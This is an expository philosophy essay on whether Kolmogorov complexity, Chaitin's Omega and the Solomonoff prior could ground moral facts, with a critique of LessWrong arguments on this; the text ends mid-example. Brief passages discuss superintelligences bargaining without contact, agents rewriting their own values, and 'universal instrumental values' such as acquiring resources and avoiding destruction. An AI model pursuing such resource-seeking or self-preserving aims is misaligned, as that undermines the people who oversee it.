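# Can algorithmic information theory ground moral facts?

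## What would it mean to ground morality in algorithmic information?

Algorithmic information theory measures how much information an object contains by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A long string of identical digits contains little information, because a short program can print it. A long record of coin tosses almost always contains a lot, because the shortest program that prints it is about as long as the record itself.

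Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea of algorithmic information independently in the mid-1960s. According to *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025), Solomonoff was motivated by induction, Kolmogorov by information and Chaitin by randomness. Ethics was not among these motives, but a few later writers have proposed that the theory's quantities could serve as a standard of right conduct, pick out the one correct account of what is good, or measure how much each mind or each possible world counts.

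Once someone has chosen a programming language, mathematics fixes the complexity of every object, regardless of anyone's wishes or upbringing. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, go further and call the complexity of an object "an intrinsic property of that object". This appeals to philosophers who think some acts are wrong whatever people feel about them, because they want moral facts to have roughly the same independence. The resemblance may be superficial, but judging that requires the definitions, most of which a reader can work through by hand on a machine with four programs.

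### A machine and its programs

Algorithmic information theory starts with the Turing machine, an idealised computer that has unlimited memory and follows a finite table of rules. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which nearly everyone in the field accepts, for anything a fixed procedure can compute, there is a Turing machine that computes it. Some Turing machines are also universal, meaning that when given a description of any other machine, followed by that machine's program, they produce whatever that machine would have produced. Theorists choose one universal machine and use it throughout. Choosing this reference machine amounts to choosing a programming language.

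Its programs are strings of 0s and 1s that must be prefix-free, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. The machine can therefore detect the end of a program without an end marker. Bédard's example of a prefix-free set is 0, 10, 110 and 111. The stream 0111010110 splits into members of that set in only one way (0, 111, 0, 10, 110), and a reader can make each cut as soon as the last digit of a member arrives.

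Those four strings are the programs of a toy machine. The middle column gives the probability of producing each program by flipping a fair coin, with heads for 1 and tails for 0.

| Program | Chance by coin flips | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | prints A and halts |
| 10 | 1/4 | prints B and halts |
| 110 | 1/8 | runs for ever |
| 111 | 1/8 | prints A and halts |

Unlike a real reference machine, the toy is not universal. It has four programs, prints two letters and cannot simulate other machines. But its description specifies everything it does, including that program 110 never halts. No general method can determine which programs halt on a universal machine, as Alan Turing proved in 1936. This difficulty is called the halting problem.

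### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine U print x and halt:

$$K(x)=\min\{\,|p| : U(p)=x\,\}$$

|p| is the length of the program p. On the toy machine, K(A) = 1 and K(B) = 2. K(A) is 1 because the one-digit program 0 prints A. The program 111 also prints A, but it is longer, so it doesn't affect K(A).

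On a universal machine, a program that prints ten thousand 1s needs only a short loop and the number 10,000, which takes about 14 bits to write down. Printing the first ten thousand digits of π takes a program only a little longer. Most strings have no such shortcut, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Among strings of any given length, fewer than one in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself. High complexity in this sense means a lack of pattern, so a page of random letters has a higher K than a page of a novel of the same length.

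K also doesn't depend on what a string means. Grünwald and Vitányi recall a workshop where several participants objected that algorithmic information lacks "aboutness" and so isn't really information. They replied that one string can supply nearly everything needed to compute another, even if neither describes the outside world, and that "information" is a fair word for this. They seem right about the word, but we still shouldn't expect K to distinguish a cry for help from an equally compressible string of nonsense.

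The definition mentions U, so a different reference machine will in general give different numbers. The invariance theorem limits the damage. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant C such that

$$|K_U(x)-K_V(x)|\le C\quad\text{for every } x$$

and C depends on the two machines but not on x. The proof is a remark about compilers. Suppose the shortest Java program for some string is 800 bits long, and that a LISP program for running Java code takes 5,000 bits. Then the LISP program followed by the Java program prints the string, so the string's complexity in LISP is at most 5,800 bits. The same 5,000 bits cover every other string too. A compiler in the other direction gives the other half of the inequality.

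Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, compare choosing a machine to choosing the zero of a thermometer. The constant becomes negligible relative to the total for very long strings, but it may dominate the total for a single short string. This is why Grünwald and Vitányi regard a bare statement that some object has complexity b as not very meaningful, and why critics and defenders of the moral proposals dispute how much the reference machine matters.

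Another problem is that no program can compute K. If one could, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds 1,100 bits. Suppose the instructions for doing this take 1,000 bits, and writing the number 1,100 in self-delimiting form takes about 21 more. The resulting program of about 1,021 bits would print a string that no program of 1,100 bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so no program can compute K. If the instructions took more than 1,000 bits, a higher target would lead to the same contradiction. Bédard presents the argument as a formal descendant of Berry's paradox, which concerns the smallest number that no phrase of twenty syllables or fewer can describe. The paradox is that this phrase, in its tightest wording, describes the number in nineteen syllables.

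We can approximate K from above by running every program side by side, a few steps at a time, and recording the shortest one so far that has printed x. This record eventually becomes correct, but we can't in general know when, because a shorter program may still be running and we may have no way to tell whether it will ever stop.

### Programs chosen by coin flips

K attends only to the single best program. A second quantity takes all of them into account. Let coin flips supply the reference machine's program, one digit each time the machine reads another. The algorithmic probability of x, written m(x), is the chance that the machine then prints x and halts:

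$$m(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x}2^{-|p|}$$

Two programs of the toy machine print A, with chances of 1/2 and 1/8, so m(A) = 0.625. One program prints B, with a chance of 1/4, so m(B) = 0.25.

The prefix-free restriction keeps the sum finite. Solomonoff's original version lacked it, and the sum was infinite. If a machine prints x once it has read a certain opening, whatever follows, then every continuation of that opening counts as a separate program. There are 2ⁿ continuations of length n, and each contributes a share proportional to 2⁻ⁿ, so every length adds the same amount and the total grows without limit. In a prefix-free set, the probabilities of all the programs add up to at most 1, by Kraft's inequality.

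The shortest program contributes 2 to the power −K(x), so m(x) is always at least that large. The coding theorem, which Leonid Levin proved in 1974, adds that it is never larger by more than a constant factor:

$$2^{-K(x)}\le m(x)\le c\cdot 2^{-K(x)}$$

On the toy machine the two sides are 0.5 and 0.625 for A, and they are equal for B. Simple objects are therefore much more probable than complex ones. Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, consider a string of one hundred 1s. If coin flips choose each bit of the string, it appears with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, about one in 10³⁰, the same as any other string of that length. If coin flips instead choose the bits of a program, and the reference machine has a 50-bit program for the string, it appears at least 10¹⁵ times as often. Changing the reference machine changes m(x) by at most a constant factor (MathWorld, *Algorithmic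 Probability*), which is the invariance theorem stated in terms of probabilities.

Add up the chances of all the programs that halt, whatever they print, and the total is the halting probability, Ω:

$$\Omega=\sum_{p\ \text{halts}}2^{-|p|}$$

For the toy machine Ω = 0.625 + 0.25 = 0.875. The missing eighth belongs to 110.

Chaitin introduced Ω, whose digits can be used to work out which programs halt. Suppose someone knows that the toy machine's Ω is 0.875 but does not know which of its four programs halt. They start all four, and after a while 0, 10 and 111 have stopped. The chances of these three add up to 0.875. If 110 ever stopped, the total would be 1, so it must run forever. The same reasoning works on a universal machine, where the first N binary digits of Ω are enough to determine which programs up to N bits long will halt (Chaitin 2002). Many mathematical questions are equivalent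 to asking whether a particular program halts. Bédard's example is a short program that checks each even number greater than 2 in turn for a way to write it as the sum of two primes, and halts only if it finds one that can't be written that way. This program halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. No program can compute Ω, because such a program would solve the halting problem.

### From program lengths to predictions

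Solomonoff wanted these probabilities for learning from evidence. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a probability for each hypothesis, called the prior, and revises it by Bayes' rule as data come in. Under this rule, the new probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its old probability multiplied by the probability of the data under that hypothesis. The rule does not supply the prior. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, describes the prevailing view among Bayesians that the prior expresses assumptions nobody can justify in any absolute sense. Solomonoff proposed using algorithmic probability as the prior, and in that role it is called the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior.

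Hutter and colleagues credit the idea to two old maxims. Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that fits the facts, and the universal prior gives every computable hypothesis some probability. William of Ockham's razor favours the simplest explanation, and the universal prior gives shorter programs more probability. The toy machine can show how evidence changes these probabilities. Suppose someone flips coins to produce a program, runs it out of sight and reports that it printed A. That rules out programs 10 and 110. Programs 0 and 111 began with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, which become 0.8 and 0.2 when rescaled to add up to 1. Both explanations are kept, and the shorter one is four times as probable.

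Solomonoff induction extends this to a stream of observations, coded as a growing string of 0s and 1s, and allows programs that print forever. It gives each program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length and discards every program whose output contradicts the string so far. The probability that the next observation will be a 1 is the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs whose next digit is 1. If M(x) is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x, that probability is M(x1)/M(x). *Realism about the external world* (2026) works through the example of an unbroken run of 1s, in which the probability of another 1 approaches certainty as the run gets longer.

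If a computable process generates the observations and can be described in 100 bits, the method's expected squared prediction errors, summed over an infinite future, are guaranteed to be no more than about 35. This limit rises in proportion to the length of the description. The guarantee does not hold if the process is not computable, and Sterkenburg considers computability a real assumption about nature that is hard to evaluate.

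The drawback is that nobody can carry out Solomonoff's method, and the same is true of any method that can learn every computable pattern. Hilary Putnam showed this in 1963, in an argument that Sterkenburg restates. Given any computable method, one can build a string by running the method at each step and then writing down a digit to which it assigns no higher probability than the other. The string is computable because the method is, but the method never learns to predict it.

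### Utility, moral facts and grounding

So far there has been nothing here about what anyone should do. The standard theory of decision gets from beliefs to choices by way of a second ingredient, the utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome to represent how good it is, or how strongly someone prefers it. The expected utility of an act is the average of those numbers, with each outcome weighted by its probability given the act:

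$$EU(a)=\sum_{o}P(o\mid a)\,U(o)$$

(U here is the utility function, not the reference machine.) The theory recommends the act with the highest expected utility. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, a long 2011 defence of Solomonoff's approach, gives the example of a choice between a certain 10 dollars and an even chance of 100. If utility is money, the gamble has an expected utility of 50 and the sure thing 10, so the theory recommends the gamble. For a traveller who needs exactly 10 dollars for the last bus home and has no use for more, the sure thing has a utility of 1 and the gamble 0.5, so the theory recommends the sure thing, even though the probabilities are the same.

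A medical example from the *Treatise* has the same structure. A patient has a 10 per cent chance of cancer. The loss from overlooking a cancer is 1, in suitable units, and the loss from treating a healthy patient is 0.01. Acting as though the patient has cancer has an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.009, while acting as though the patient is well has an expected loss of 0.1. So the doctor should act on a hypothesis that is probably false. If the loss from needless treatment were 0.2, the advice would reverse, even though no one had learned anything new about the patient.

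Decision theory usually takes the utility function as given, and it represents whatever the agent cares about. But several of the moral proposals require a privileged utility function, one that is correct for every agent regardless of what that agent wants.

The idea that there could be objective moral facts belongs to moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or feels about them. For a realist, torturing a child for amusement would be wrong even if everybody approved. There are several ways to disagree. An error theorist holds that people try to state such facts when they make moral claims, but fail because there are none. An expressivist holds that people use moral sentences chiefly to express attitudes, and not to describe anything. A relativist accepts that there are moral truths but thinks they depend on the outlook of a person or a society.

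Realists also disagree about what moral facts are. Some identify them with natural facts, such as facts about suffering or flourishing, and others think they are a distinct kind of fact. A realist who appealed to algorithmic information theory would be making the less common suggestion that moral facts rest at least partly on mathematical ones.

Philosophers replace the vague phrase "rest on" with a stricter notion, grounding. One fact grounds another when the second holds in virtue of the first, and the first explains it. For example, a vase is fragile in virtue of the way its molecules bond. The explanation runs in only one direction, since the fragility does not explain the bonds. Grounding also requires more than reliable correlation. A thermometer reading rises and falls with a fever, but no patient is feverish in virtue of the reading.

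This last point needs special care with mathematical quantities. A common first test for whether one thing depends on another is to ask whether the second could have differed without any difference in the first. But mathematical truths cannot vary. Once the reference machine is fixed, the third binary digit of Ω is the same in every possible situation, including every situation in which someone tells a cruel lie. So there is a perfect connection between that digit and the wrongness of cruel lies, but it explains nothing. Anyone who wants to ground a moral fact in Ω, K or m has to show that the number is part of why the act is wrong.

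A quantity can also be a good guide to moral truth without grounding it. Scientists who prefer simple theories think that simplicity helps them find out what keeps the planets in orbit, not that simplicity itself keeps them there.

### Four claims that sound alike

The phrase "algorithmic information theory grounds morality" could mean at least four things.

1. A formal quantity is the standard of right action: an act is right to the extent that it matches what an ideal decision-maker would choose who knew that quantity in full, for example every digit of Ω.
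2. A formal quantity selects the true moral theory or the privileged utility function, for instance because the correct one is whichever has the shortest program.
3. A formal quantity is itself what has value, so that a world is better for containing more of it; one candidate is logical depth, roughly the running time of an object's shortest program, which its proponents offer as a measure of organised complexity.
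4. A formal quantity fixes how much each mind or world counts, so that a moral reckoning multiplies the welfare in a world by, say, that world's algorithmic probability.

The toy machine shows that these have little to do with one another. If moral theory A has a shorter program than moral theory B, a person who uses simplicity to find the true theory will choose A.

Now let A and B be two worlds, with one happy inhabitant in A and ten equally happy ones in B. A person who weights worlds by algorithmic probability assigns A a value of 0.625 × 1 = 0.625 and B a value of 0.25 × 10 = 2.5. Each inhabitant of B counts only two fifths as much as the inhabitant of A, but B as a whole counts four times as much as A. A person who thinks that complexity itself is valuable need not count inhabitants. On that view, B is better because its K is 2 and A's is 1, and B would be better even if it had no inhabitants.

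The idea of an ideal decision-maker concerns actions rather than theories or worlds. Suppose somebody has started program 110 and is wondering how long to wait for the result. An agent who knew that Ω was 0.875 would see the other three programs finish, infer that 110 never will, and leave at once. If that agent's choice is the standard of right action, the person who stays is acting wrongly, even if they had no way of finding that out.

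## Can the halting probability serve as a standard of right action?

Will Newsome proposed a standard of this kind in 2012 on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and decision theory. His proposal was a comment a few sentences long, which he offered as a condensed clarification of an intuition. Set out as premises, it goes roughly like this:

1. Objective morality is the same thing as the objectively optimal policy for making decisions. (Newsome allowed that "justified" might be a better word than "optimal".)
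2. The digits of Ω yield an oracle for the halting problem, which is a source of correct answers about whether any given program halts.
3. A policy that leaves any of those digits unused is less optimal, or less justified, than one that uses them all.
4. A policy that uses them all is omniscient, at least within the standard models of computation.
5. So this policy is an objective standard, and we can compare human decision-making with it, muddled as our beliefs and preferences are.

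Only the claim about the oracle is a theorem. Its short proof shows what kind of information the digits of Ω contain.

### How to read halting facts from Ω

Suppose someone has 1,000 programs and wants to know which halt. A separate yes or no for each would take 1,000 bits. Chaitin (2006) points out in *The Halting Probability Omega* that knowing how many halt is enough, and a number up to 1,000 takes only about 10 bits. If the number is 613, they can run all the programs side by side until 613 have stopped. The other 387 will never halt.

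Ω works the same way, except that short programs count for more. The toy machine's Ω is 0.875, or 0.111 in binary (a half plus a quarter plus an eighth). Suppose program 0 halts at its first step, 10 at its fourth and 111 at its ninth. Someone who knows only the opening digits of Ω runs all four programs side by side and keeps a running total of the chances of those that have halted.

| Opening digits of Ω | Total to wait for | Step at which it arrives | Programs this settles |
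|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | those of 1 bit |
| 0.11 | 0.75 | 4 | those of up to 2 bits |
| 0.111 | 0.875 | 9 | those of up to 3 bits |

The last row shows, as before, that program 110 never halts, but it uses only the first three binary digits of Ω. Any number whose binary digits begin 0.111 is less than 1, and the total would reach 1 if 110 halted.

The general proof is the same. Write Ωₙ for the number given by the first n digits of Ω. The digits after that can add less than 2 to the power −n, so

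$$\Omega_n\le\Omega<\Omega_n+2^{-n}$$

Suppose we run all programs in parallel until the total reaches Ωₙ. Any program of n bits or fewer that halted later would add at least 2⁻ⁿ and push the total above Ω, which is impossible because Ω is the total for all programs that ever halt. So every program of n bits or fewer that will ever halt has already done so.

The wait always ends, but no program can compute from n how long it could last. If one could, we could run each program for that long, see whether it had stopped, and so solve the halting problem without Ω. An agent with every digit of Ω and an ordinary computer might therefore still be waiting when the time to act has passed, so Newsome's ideal policy needs unlimited computing speed as well as the digits.

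Nobody could write the policy down either. Chaitin (2015) explains in *An Algorithmic God* that a mathematical theory whose axioms contain N bits of information can determine at most N digits of Ω. Any finite set of principles can therefore determine only finitely many digits. This doesn't refute Newsome, since many realists accept that nobody can know some moral truths, but it means we could only ever compare ourselves with part of the standard.

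### What the digits would settle

Knowing the digits of Ω would settle many questions in mathematics, including every conjecture that a single counterexample would refute, such as Goldbach's. Chaitin's example is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, which is true if and only if a certain search never halts. In principle, a relatively small number of digits of Ω would be enough to show whether that search halts.

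Knowing which ordinary programs halt is not in general enough to settle claims of other forms, such as the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Neither finding another pair nor going a long stretch without one would settle that claim. *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* (Salehi, 2023) gives an example from logic. Checking whether one infinite set of axioms proves everything in another requires a stronger oracle, which solves the halting problem for machines that already have a halting oracle.

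The idea of an omniscient policy is awkward because Turing's proof also applies to machines that can consult Ω. No such machine can determine which machines of its own kind halt. A stronger oracle would settle that question, but the same question would arise for machines that consult the stronger oracle, and so on without end. A policy that uses all of Ω is therefore less well informed than one that also uses the next oracle. Newsome's qualification about standard models of computation allows for this, but why should the standard of right action use only the first oracle?

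Ω also contains no information about contingent facts. Its digits are the same whether or not the mushrooms on the table are poisonous, and most of what a conscientious person needs to know is of that kind, rather than mathematical like the truth of Goldbach's conjecture.

Ω could bear on a moral question only if the question were first restated as whether a program halts. Suppose a doctor is wondering whether to tell a dying patient a comforting lie. One programmer writes a program that simulates both futures and halts if the lie leads to less suffering. Another writes a program that simulates the patient, fully informed, and halts if the patient objects to the deception. Given a complete description of the situation, the digits of Ω would settle whether each program halts, and perhaps both do. A utilitarian and a defender of honesty disagree about which program expresses the moral question,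 and they could go on disagreeing even if they both knew every digit of Ω.

The same thing happens when somebody builds the halting problem into the values themselves. *Does the Utility Function Halt?*, another LessWrong discussion, opens by supposing that somebody has written a function that scores every state of the universe, and asks whether a universe in which a certain program halts is better than one in which it wastes energy in an endless loop. One reply numbers the possible universes and assigns a utility of 1 dollar to each universe whose number describes a halting machine, and nothing to the rest. No program can compute this utility function, though an agent with Ω could. But somebody had to decide that halting was worth a dollar, and could just as well have assigned the dollar to looping. The reply also points out that if the universe has only finitely many states, a program can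 look up their utilities in a table, so even the most complicated values don't require Ω.

An oracle for Ω would help moral philosophers with one thing, checking whether a moral code is consistent. If they write the code as a set of formal axioms, a program can derive the consequences one by one and halt if it reaches a contradiction. Ω would settle whether that program ever halts. The result would be worth knowing, but a code that commands only cruelty might well be consistent too.

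Even a number that recorded every moral truth would not ground any of them, and Ω records far less. Chaitin describes a number that the mathematician Émile Borel imagined in 1927. Borel supposed that someone had listed every yes-or-no question in French, and defined a number whose successive digits answer them in order. Some of these questions are moral ones, and if these have correct answers, anyone who could read the number would have a perfect guide to right and wrong. But the digit that answers whether torture is wrong would have its value because torture is wrong, not the other way round.

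### The same knowledge serves opposite ends

The first reply to Newsome in the thread was that a decision is at best optimal for a particular utility function. If the ideal agent had a different function, the optimal policy might be to cover the universe with paperclips.

Knowing whether a program will halt can be equally useful to people with opposite aims. Suppose two people are watching a computer run a program, and each thinks there is an even chance that it will ever halt. The first wants the result, so leaving the program running is worth 10 to her if it halts and −10 if it doesn't. The second is spiteful and wants the computer to be busy forever so that nobody else can use it. Leaving the program running is worth −10 to him if it halts and 10 if it doesn't. Switching it off is worth 0 to both. Without further information, both choices have an expected value of 0 for each of them.

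Once both are told whether the program halts, she leaves it running only if it halts, he leaves it running only if it never does, and whoever leaves it running gains 10. Before they hear the answer, each can expect to gain 5 from hearing it. I. J. Good showed in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of someone who maximises it, whatever the utility function. So Newsome was right that an agent who ignores digits of Ω can do no better, by its own utility function, than one who uses them. But this is true of the spiteful agent too, and there is an Ω-using policy for each utility function. Newsome's conclusion refers to *the* policy that uses all the digits, and nothing in the premises picks one out.

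Newsome had reasons to doubt that beliefs and preferences can be separated so neatly. An observer can't infer both from a person's decisions. Someone who will pay up to 10 euros for an umbrella may think that rain has a 20 per cent chance and would pay 50 to avoid a soaking, or may think that it has a 50 per cent chance and would pay only 20. Either way, the expected loss is 10 euros. Newsome suspected that beliefs and values are special cases of something more fundamental. Even if they are, correcting the mixture in every way that knowledge allows would leave more than one possibility, because the two people at the computer act differently in both cases even when they know everything relevant. Their policies differ however an observer divides them into beliefs and values.

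Newsome also doubted that an agent would keep a narrow goal once it became wise. A commenter proposed a program running on an ideal machine, whose utility depends on whether it outputs a proof of Goldbach's conjecture and how long it takes. Newsome replied, in effect, that this would be a device for manipulating symbols, and that one could call the planet Saturn an agent in the same sense. The commenter then asked whether the device would produce the proof. If it would, the commenter argued, we can predict what it does from its apparent goal, and it hardly matters whether we call it an agent. The commenter also asked whether such predictions would fail when the goals get complicated, when the reasoning gets hard, or when the machine is part of the world it is trying to change.

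Newsome's worry has some basis. The same commenter described a self-interested agent that would soon rewrite its own values, because its original concern for its moment-to-moment experiences was not stable under reflection. But the commenter expected the agent to end up caring about copies of itself, which still looks a lot like self-interest, so reflection may rule out some goals without ruling out the bad ones.

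### Does the argument need Ω?

That commenter also suspected that Ω was doing no work. The talk of its digits seemed to conceal some basic intuitions about computability and approximation, and to smuggle in mysticism, which was misleading because it was superfluous rather than because it made no sense. We can test this by taking Ω out. The argument then begins from the observation that an agent who knew which programs halt would be better informed than one who didn't, and it goes through, or fails to, exactly as before. (A reply to the commenter proposed one connection with Ω, involving an agent who tampers with another's prior probabilities, but that idea makes no use of the digits either.)

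The charge of mysticism had some basis in what Newsome wrote elsewhere on the forum. He treated objective morality, the optimal decision theory, Ω and the God of Aquinas and Leibniz as more or less the same thing. Another commenter asked how anyone could use Ω to learn the attributes of such a God and advised Newsome to work out the details of the ethics first.

According to Chaitin, Leibniz stated an early version of the idea behind algorithmic information theory in 1686, that a law must be simpler than the facts it covers. But Leibniz also held that nothing is true without a reason, and Chaitin argues that the digits of Ω refute this principle because they have no reason simpler than themselves. People who ask why an act is wrong are asking for a reason, so it would be strange to answer them by citing the digits of Ω, which have no simpler reason behind them.

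There has even been a dispute about whether Ω is a probability. Salehi, in work with Manizheh Jalilvand and Behzad Nikzad, argues that it is not the probability that a randomly chosen finite string is a halting program. A probability must lie between 0 and 1, and it also requires a set of possible outcomes whose probabilities add up to 1. For finite strings, the obvious ways of supplying such a set give a value other than Ω.

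If we choose a length of 1, 2 or 3 bits with equal probability and flip that many coins, the toy machine's halting programs 0, 10 and 111 come up with probabilities 1/6, 1/12 and 1/24. The total chance of halting is 7/24, or about 0.29, whereas Ω is 0.875. No other weighting of the lengths brings the total up to Ω. Salehi states this result for any probability measure on finite strings, but the proof assumes that strings of equal length are equally probable. Without that assumption, one could put all the probability on a single halting program and make the chance of halting 1.

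Salehi accepts that Ω is a probability in a different experiment, where it is the chance that an infinite sequence of coin flips begins with a halting program. A machine in effect performs this experiment when it reads coin flips one at a time and stops reading once the program is complete, so the usual definition still holds. Salehi would still prefer to divide Ω by the combined probability of all programs, halting or not, and suggests several other definitions that should keep most of Ω's properties.

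None of this weakens Newsome's argument, which uses the digits of Ω but doesn't depend on what they are the probability of. It does make Ω look less special. Any number that encodes the same halting facts would work, including the less compact one that uses one digit per program, and the digits of Ω vary with the reference machine.

### Bargaining without contact

The same commenter offered a more charitable reading. Newsome may have meant that agents who start with different goals would all act alike if they were wise enough, because they would implicitly bargain with one another and pursue one mixture of all their values. If so, the objection that knowledge serves any utility function would be much weaker, since agents with different utility functions would still follow the same policy.

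Two hypothetical agents live in galaxies so far apart that no signal can pass between them. One cares about forests everywhere, and the other cares about temples everywhere. Each controls one planet. An agent that uses its planet only for its own aim produces 4 units of what it wants and none of what the other wants. An agent that builds temples among trees produces 3 units of each. The table gives the total each agent gets, with the forest-lover's first.

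| | Temple-lover builds both | Temple-lover builds only temples |
|---|---|---|
| **Forest-lover builds both** | 6 and 6 | 3 and 7 |
| **Forest-lover plants only forests** | 7 and 3 | 4 and 4 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent gets one more unit by serving only its own aim, whatever the other does, but if both do so, they get 4 each instead of the 6 they could have had.

Suppose that each agent knows the other's values and exactly how the other makes decisions. Each works out the bargain they would strike if they could meet, and acts as if they had struck it, provided it can reliably predict that the other will do the same. Neither can exploit the other, because the other would predict the attempt. That leaves a choice between 6 each and 4 each, so without ever communicating, they both build forests with temples in them, and an observer who saw only the planets would think they had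 the same goal.

With enough agents, the result would be a common goal, which the commenter called an "overgoal". Even an entirely selfish agent would serve it, because the others would serve that agent's interests in return. The commenter thought this plausible but not very likely, and placed it as the most ambitious in a range of views about how much altruism self-interest can justify. The most modest view is that self-interest justifies cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and the case for that is much better.

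The ideally wise agents of Newsome's argument could not in general use Ω to predict one another. Predicting another agent means working out what a program will do, and if each agent simulates the other, including the other's simulation of it, the process may never halt. An agent with Ω could determine what any ordinary program will do, but another agent that consults Ω is not an ordinary program.

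One participant asked how an agent's values enter the mixture. If we learn what an agent values from its decisions, and its decisions reflect everybody's values, its own values seem to disappear. Another answered that the bargain depends on the values themselves, which each agent takes into account before anyone acts. Decisions alone are not enough, because many different sets of values can lead to the same decision. In the example, the forest-lover's preference for forests affects what the temple-lover does, even though both end up doing the same thing.

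It is harder to say what the mixture should contain. A simple version adds up the agents' utility functions, with a weight for each:

$$V(o)=\sum_i w_i\,U_i(o)$$

V(o) is the value of outcome o according to the mixture, Uᵢ is the utility function of agent i, and wᵢ is that agent's weight. Algorithmic probability could supply the weights. Agents that are out of contact can't observe who else exists, so they need a prior probability for each possible partner, and the universal prior is an obvious candidate. An agent whose shortest description was 10 bits longer than another's would then get about a thousandth of the other's weight.

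But a bargainer has to consider what a partner can do for it as well as how likely the partner is to exist. An agent that has no planet can do nothing for the forest-lover, who therefore has no reason to do anything for it, however probable its existence. The weights also have no definite meaning until somebody fixes the units of each utility function, because doubling all the numbers in one agent's function doubles its influence on the sum without changing its preferences. And maximizing the sum can produce a very lopsided division. If two agents are dividing ten cakes, value every cake equally, and have weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the sum is highest when the first gets all ten. The second might agree to this in advance if it expected to be the favoured one often enough, but it would have to trust the arrangement a good deal.

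The critics in the thread concentrated on cases where there is nothing to bargain over. If one agent wants as many forests as possible and another wants as few as possible, they are in a zero-sum game. Every outcome is then Pareto optimal, meaning that no change can make one agent better off without making the other worse off, so no bargain can benefit both. An arbitrary collection of intelligent agents therefore need not converge on one goal. A defender of the bargaining story replied that it applied only to cases where cooperation pays, and that in other cases the agents simply behave as they would have without it. The defender didn't think Newsome was saying only that wise agents sometimes cooperate when it suits them, and thought he had started from this kind of reasoning but claimed much more than it could support.

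Agents are more likely to converge on means than on ends. Almost any long-term project goes better with more resources and less danger of being destroyed, and some LessWrong writers call such aims "universal instrumental values". They are a poor basis for morality, since agents who want the same resources are likely to fight over them. Kant gives the example of Francis I of France, who supposedly pledged to want whatever his brother Charles wanted, when both wanted Milan for themselves.

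Even if the bargain worked and included everyone with something to offer, its terms would not be moral truths in the realist's sense. Moral realists think that cruelty is wrong whatever anyone prefers, but if more of the agents enjoyed cruelty, the mixture would contain more of it. The terms would be objective in the way the price of wheat is. People can be wrong about the price and can't change it by wishing, but it depends entirely on what people want and what they have to sell.

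The bargain would also leave out anyone with nothing to trade. Animals and infants would count only if some more powerful agent cared about them. Philosophers have long raised this problem against theories like David Gauthier's, which derive morality from agreements among self-interested people. It seems to me a serious objection to calling the bargain morality, but not to the prediction that wise agents would keep it.

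### One utility function for the multiverse

A later LessWrong commenter tried to derive moral realism from bargains of this kind by appealing to evolution. The commenter assumes a multiverse, a vast collection of universes that includes ours, and argues that civilisations of social organisms create most superintelligences, AI systems far more capable than people. Such organisms tend to evolve similar instincts, such as cooperating first and then repaying others in kind, and their moral systems generalise those instincts. Some of the superintelligences share their makers' values. Most do not, but their goals could be almost anything, so they roughly cancel out.

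Trade without contact among all these superintelligences would therefore tend towards one utility function, close to the values that social creatures most often evolve. A superintelligence built on Earth could work this out, simulate the history of typical civilisations to find the details, and partly adopt the result as its own goal. The commenter concluded that there is a correct utility function, that reasoning and evidence can bring us closer to it, and that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on it.

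One commenter had said at the outset that moral reasoning has no guarantee of convergence like the one Solomonoff induction has for prediction. The same commenter replied that a multiverse does not constrain values nearly enough. It would contain infinitely many superintelligences that share their makers' values and infinitely many that don't, so the two groups would cancel out. Trades would form local bubbles with their own moral systems rather than a single economy, and no one would have a reason to join a larger bubble.

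The appeal to infinity is too quick, because two infinite groups can have very different shares once we decide how to measure them. There are infinitely many even numbers and infinitely many multiples of 100, but half the numbers up to a million are even and only one in a hundred is a multiple of 100. We could measure shares of universes by weighting each universe by its algorithmic probability, since those probabilities add up to at most 1. The supposedly correct utility function would then depend on the choice of weights.

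The claim that alien goals cancel out is even weaker. Goals can be arbitrary without being balanced. A paperclip-maker's influence would disappear only if an equally weighty agent wanted paperclips destroyed. And if two such agents did cancel out, neither would gain anything from the bargain with respect to paperclips, so each would do better to stay out of it and use its resources for its own purposes.

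The first commenter thought the matter was ultimately empirical. With a trustworthy superintelligence, we could simulate many civilisations and see what values they arrived at, using beings without consciousness so that nobody suffered. The second commenter agreed that this could test parts of the disagreement, but suspected that using such beings would spoil the experiment, since they might not develop the values that real beings do.

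Even a perfect experiment would show only what social creatures tend to value. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin wrote that if people were reared under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. If most civilisations in the multiverse turned out to be like that, we would learn something about the terms on which they trade, but we would have no more reason than before to kill our brothers.

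## Does an objective prior over worlds settle what an agent should want?

In another LessWrong discussion, Newsome argued that some goals are more rational than others, this time using the universal prior rather than Ω. Newsome claimed that we can transform any agent's prior and utility function into each other, and that the universal prior is objectively justifiable, so goals can be more or less rational too. Newsome dismissed the objection that the universal prior depends on the choice of reference machine. For now we can grant that some prior is correct and see what follows.

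One can be transformed into the other in the following sense. Ines and Tomas are farmers with one field each. They can sow sorghum, which yields a crop only in a dry summer, or rice, which yields one only in a wet summer. Ines gives a dry summer a probability of 0.8, and she values a sorghum crop at 1 and a rice crop at 3. She sows sorghum because its expected utility is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, while that of rice is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6.

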